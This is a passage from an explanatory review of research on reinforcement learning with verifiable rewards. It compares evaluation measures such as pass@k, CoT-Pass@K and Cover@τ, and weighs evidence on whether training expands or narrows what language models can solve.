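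Across mathematics and other tasks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some of these differences are due to chance. If both models solve a question about once in n tries and each gets n tries, the question has a 23% chance of counting as a gain and the same chance of counting as a loss. But because chance makes gains and losses equally likely, it can't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

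On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 tries, and the earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Less varied guessing could explain part of this gap. Random guessing would have beaten both models with that many tries, and Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers varied much less from sample to sample. A model whose answers vary less will get fewer right by luck, even if it hasn't lost any ability to solve the problems.

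### Counting only answers with a correct trace

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a trace.) A sample counts only if its trace and its answer are both correct. If $D$ of $G$ samples meet this standard, then

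$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

In the earlier example with ten samples, if only one of the two correct answers has a correct trace, the score for five tries falls from 78% to 50%.

Reading thousands of traces by hand would have taken too much work, so the researchers had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each trace several times. They calculated the results in three ways, accepting a trace if any, if most or if all of its verdicts were favourable. They also checked some of the verdicts on difficult problems themselves.

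They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized those solutions. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems that the training didn't cover.

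These results suggest that many of the base model's successes on AIME at large K were lucky, but the judge can make mistakes too. Suppose that 20 samples reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts each of those traces 5% of the time. It then has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. A larger K therefore raises the chance of a judging error as well as a lucky guess. Requiring every verdict to be favourable reduces this problem, and the trained model still scored well under that rule. However, the study covers only one main pair of models, and a sound trace isn't necessarily faithful.

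Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why rewards based only on answers might improve traces. Suppose 30% of traces are correct, and a correct trace leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. Then 34% of answers are correct on average. Under the scoring formula from DeepSeek's training, a correct trace scores about +1.18 on average and a faulty one about −0.51, so training favours correct traces.

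This works only if correct traces lead to correct answers more often. The researchers concede that this may not always hold, and it doesn't for the maze models trained on irrelevant traces. In the researchers' own training run, the proportion of correct traces rose steadily. But even when the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial share of its responses still contained faulty reasoning.

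### Requiring more than one success

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, Cover@τ, which doesn't require anyone to judge the traces. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its samples. At τ = 20%, for example, a problem counts if at least one in five samples is correct.

Two imaginary models illustrate how pass@k differs from Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try. Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten tries A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%. Their Cover@τ scores at τ = 80% are zero for A and 50% for B.

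The two measures are mathematically related. If $G(\tau)$ is the Cover@τ score, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. Every threshold has the same weight at k = 1, but at k = 1,024, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

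In one set of probability problems, the test answers had only 30 possible values. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries. Random guessing would have a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 tries. But only about 3% of the guesses would be right, so requiring at least 20% of tries to be correct rules out this kind of luck. The base model's score fell quickly as this threshold rose to 20%.

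The table shows average results for five types of mathematics problem that differed from those in training. The last three models are versions of the base model trained with different reinforcement learning methods. GRPO is the group-scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@20% | Cover@80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
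| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The base model solved almost no problems reliably, while all three trained models did much better. GRPO and GSPO had nearly the same pass@1, but GRPO solved more problems at least occasionally, and GSPO solved more problems reliably.

These figures show that a model can have a high pass@k at large k but very little dependable ability. This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who agree that training makes models more reliable. The right threshold depends on the task. A model that finds a correct 100-move plan once in 100 tries would score zero at τ = 20%, even though a simulator could pick out that plan and the model almost certainly didn't find it by luck. Rare successes are informative for long plans but often aren't for short numerical answers.

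### Why training can lose rare solutions

Guessing may explain some of the base models' lead at large k, but not their lead in programming. Zhou (2026) calls the reversal "pass@k inversion" in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a workshop paper from July. Zhou attributes it to problems that the base model solves rarely, roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and training samples eight responses to it at a time. About 92% of those groups will contain no correct answer, so they won't make the correct solution more likely. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's responses less varied. The rare solution may disappear before training rewards it.

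Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k would never fall at any k if training had perfect information and could raise the probability of every correct response in the ideal way. In their account, the drop in pass@k comes from having only a few samples per problem, and rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily cause it.

Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. If the base model failed all eight preliminary tries at a problem, training no longer rewarded correct answers to it and instead penalized the model for drifting from the base model's responses. On the Omni-MATH test, pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model, 68.3% after ordinary training and 73.0% with the remedy. Pass@1 was also higher with the remedy, at 29.0% compared with 25.1% after ordinary training. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost an average of 654 of the rarely solved ones, compared with 91 for training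 with the remedy.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence has problems. An appendix reports only about 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, which conflicts with the 654 in one group if both counts cover the same problems. The scores for the base model and the first ordinary training run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they may not be an independent replication.

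Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) tried another remedy in *Flat-RLVR*, from October. They changed how training updates the parameters so that the model would concentrate less on a few solutions. They report higher pass@256 in mathematics with no loss of accuracy on a single try.

### Problems the base model never solved

If training only made existing solutions more likely, it should never produce a model that solves problems the base model has no chance of solving. The clearest apparent counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots according to coloured tapes. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so models couldn't have seen the solutions before.

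In one type of puzzle, the model has to write a program that accepts any tape containing a particular sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 tries each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because every attempt failed and there was nothing to reward. The researchers succeeded by training in two stages:

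1. They gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but some now did.
2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed everything. For about 450 training steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The final model solved all 100 test puzzles. This is much better evidence of a new ability than solving a few extra mathematics problems, because a program that passes every test is hard to write by luck. If the base model failed all 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000. But the test puzzles were the same type as the training puzzles, and partial credit gave the model more guidance than rewarding only complete solutions would have. On a separate set of simulation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that trained models still struggled when a problem needed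 a qualitatively different strategy.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports a similar result for jigsaw puzzles with nine pieces.

The 2025 study found that GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the nine-piece puzzles and placed individual pieces about as well as chance. After reinforcement learning, much smaller Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solved 66% and 75%. Nine pieces can be arranged in 362,880 ways, so guessing can't explain these scores. But the scores of zero measure ordinary accuracy, not success over many tries per puzzle. The starting model in the 20-point graph-colouring test also scored 0.0% on one try, yet solved 90.1% of the puzzles within 4,096 tries.

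Even a long run of failures only puts an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model fails a problem 128 times out of 128, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures with no successes, the limit is about 0.04%.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker:

- In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a new training method solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained one solved in 4,096 samples. But a random guesser would have a 98% chance of solving any one of them in that many tries, so a single success there means little.
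- *KARL* (2026) describes a trained search agent that scored higher with two tries than its base model did with 16. Sixteen tries are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve the same problems.
- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. However, they added traces from a teacher for 20 difficult problems in each of three rounds, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only source of new solutions.

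Researchers can also exaggerate such gains by selecting problems after seeing which methods solved them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that one method solved in 16 tries but the base model and the trained model did not. The method's accuracy on them was 9.4% in the original samples but only 3.6% with 256 samples per problem, so the study doesn't count them as evidence of a new ability.

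### Equal tokens instead of equal tries

Giving two models the same number of tries can be unfair if one writes much longer responses. Shojaee and colleagues therefore gave thinking and non-thinking models the same total number of tokens. Suppose a response takes 16,000 tokens with thinking and 1,000 without. With 64,000 tokens, the thinking model gets four tries and the non-thinking model gets 64. If the thinking model is right half the time, it has a 94% chance of at least one success. A non-thinking model that is right only 5% of the time has a 96% chance, so its extra tries make up for a tenfold difference in accuracy.

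Shojaee and colleagues found that thinking and non-thinking models performed about equally well on MATH-500 under this rule. The thinking models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 one. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the problems needed more reasoning or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data.

Averaged over the four puzzles, the results fell into the same three ranges as ordinary accuracy, with the thinking models clearly ahead only on medium-sized puzzles. That advantage is good evidence that traces can be useful, because the non-thinking models couldn't catch up even with many more chances and a simulator to pick out any success. However, the averages don't show how much each puzzle contributed.

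Giving both models the same number of tokens can favour either the base model or the trained one. In Wu and colleagues' measurements on the 2024 AIME, the average response grew from 1,247 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B to 6,908 in its trained version, so the base model would get more than five tries for every one by the trained model. ProRL's responses were shorter than its starting model's, at 7,786 tokens compared with 16,363, so the trained model would get about twice as many tries.

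When a model fails a large puzzle on every one of many tries, occasional slips are unlikely to be the reason. But the model could still know the method and slip so often that it almost never finishes.
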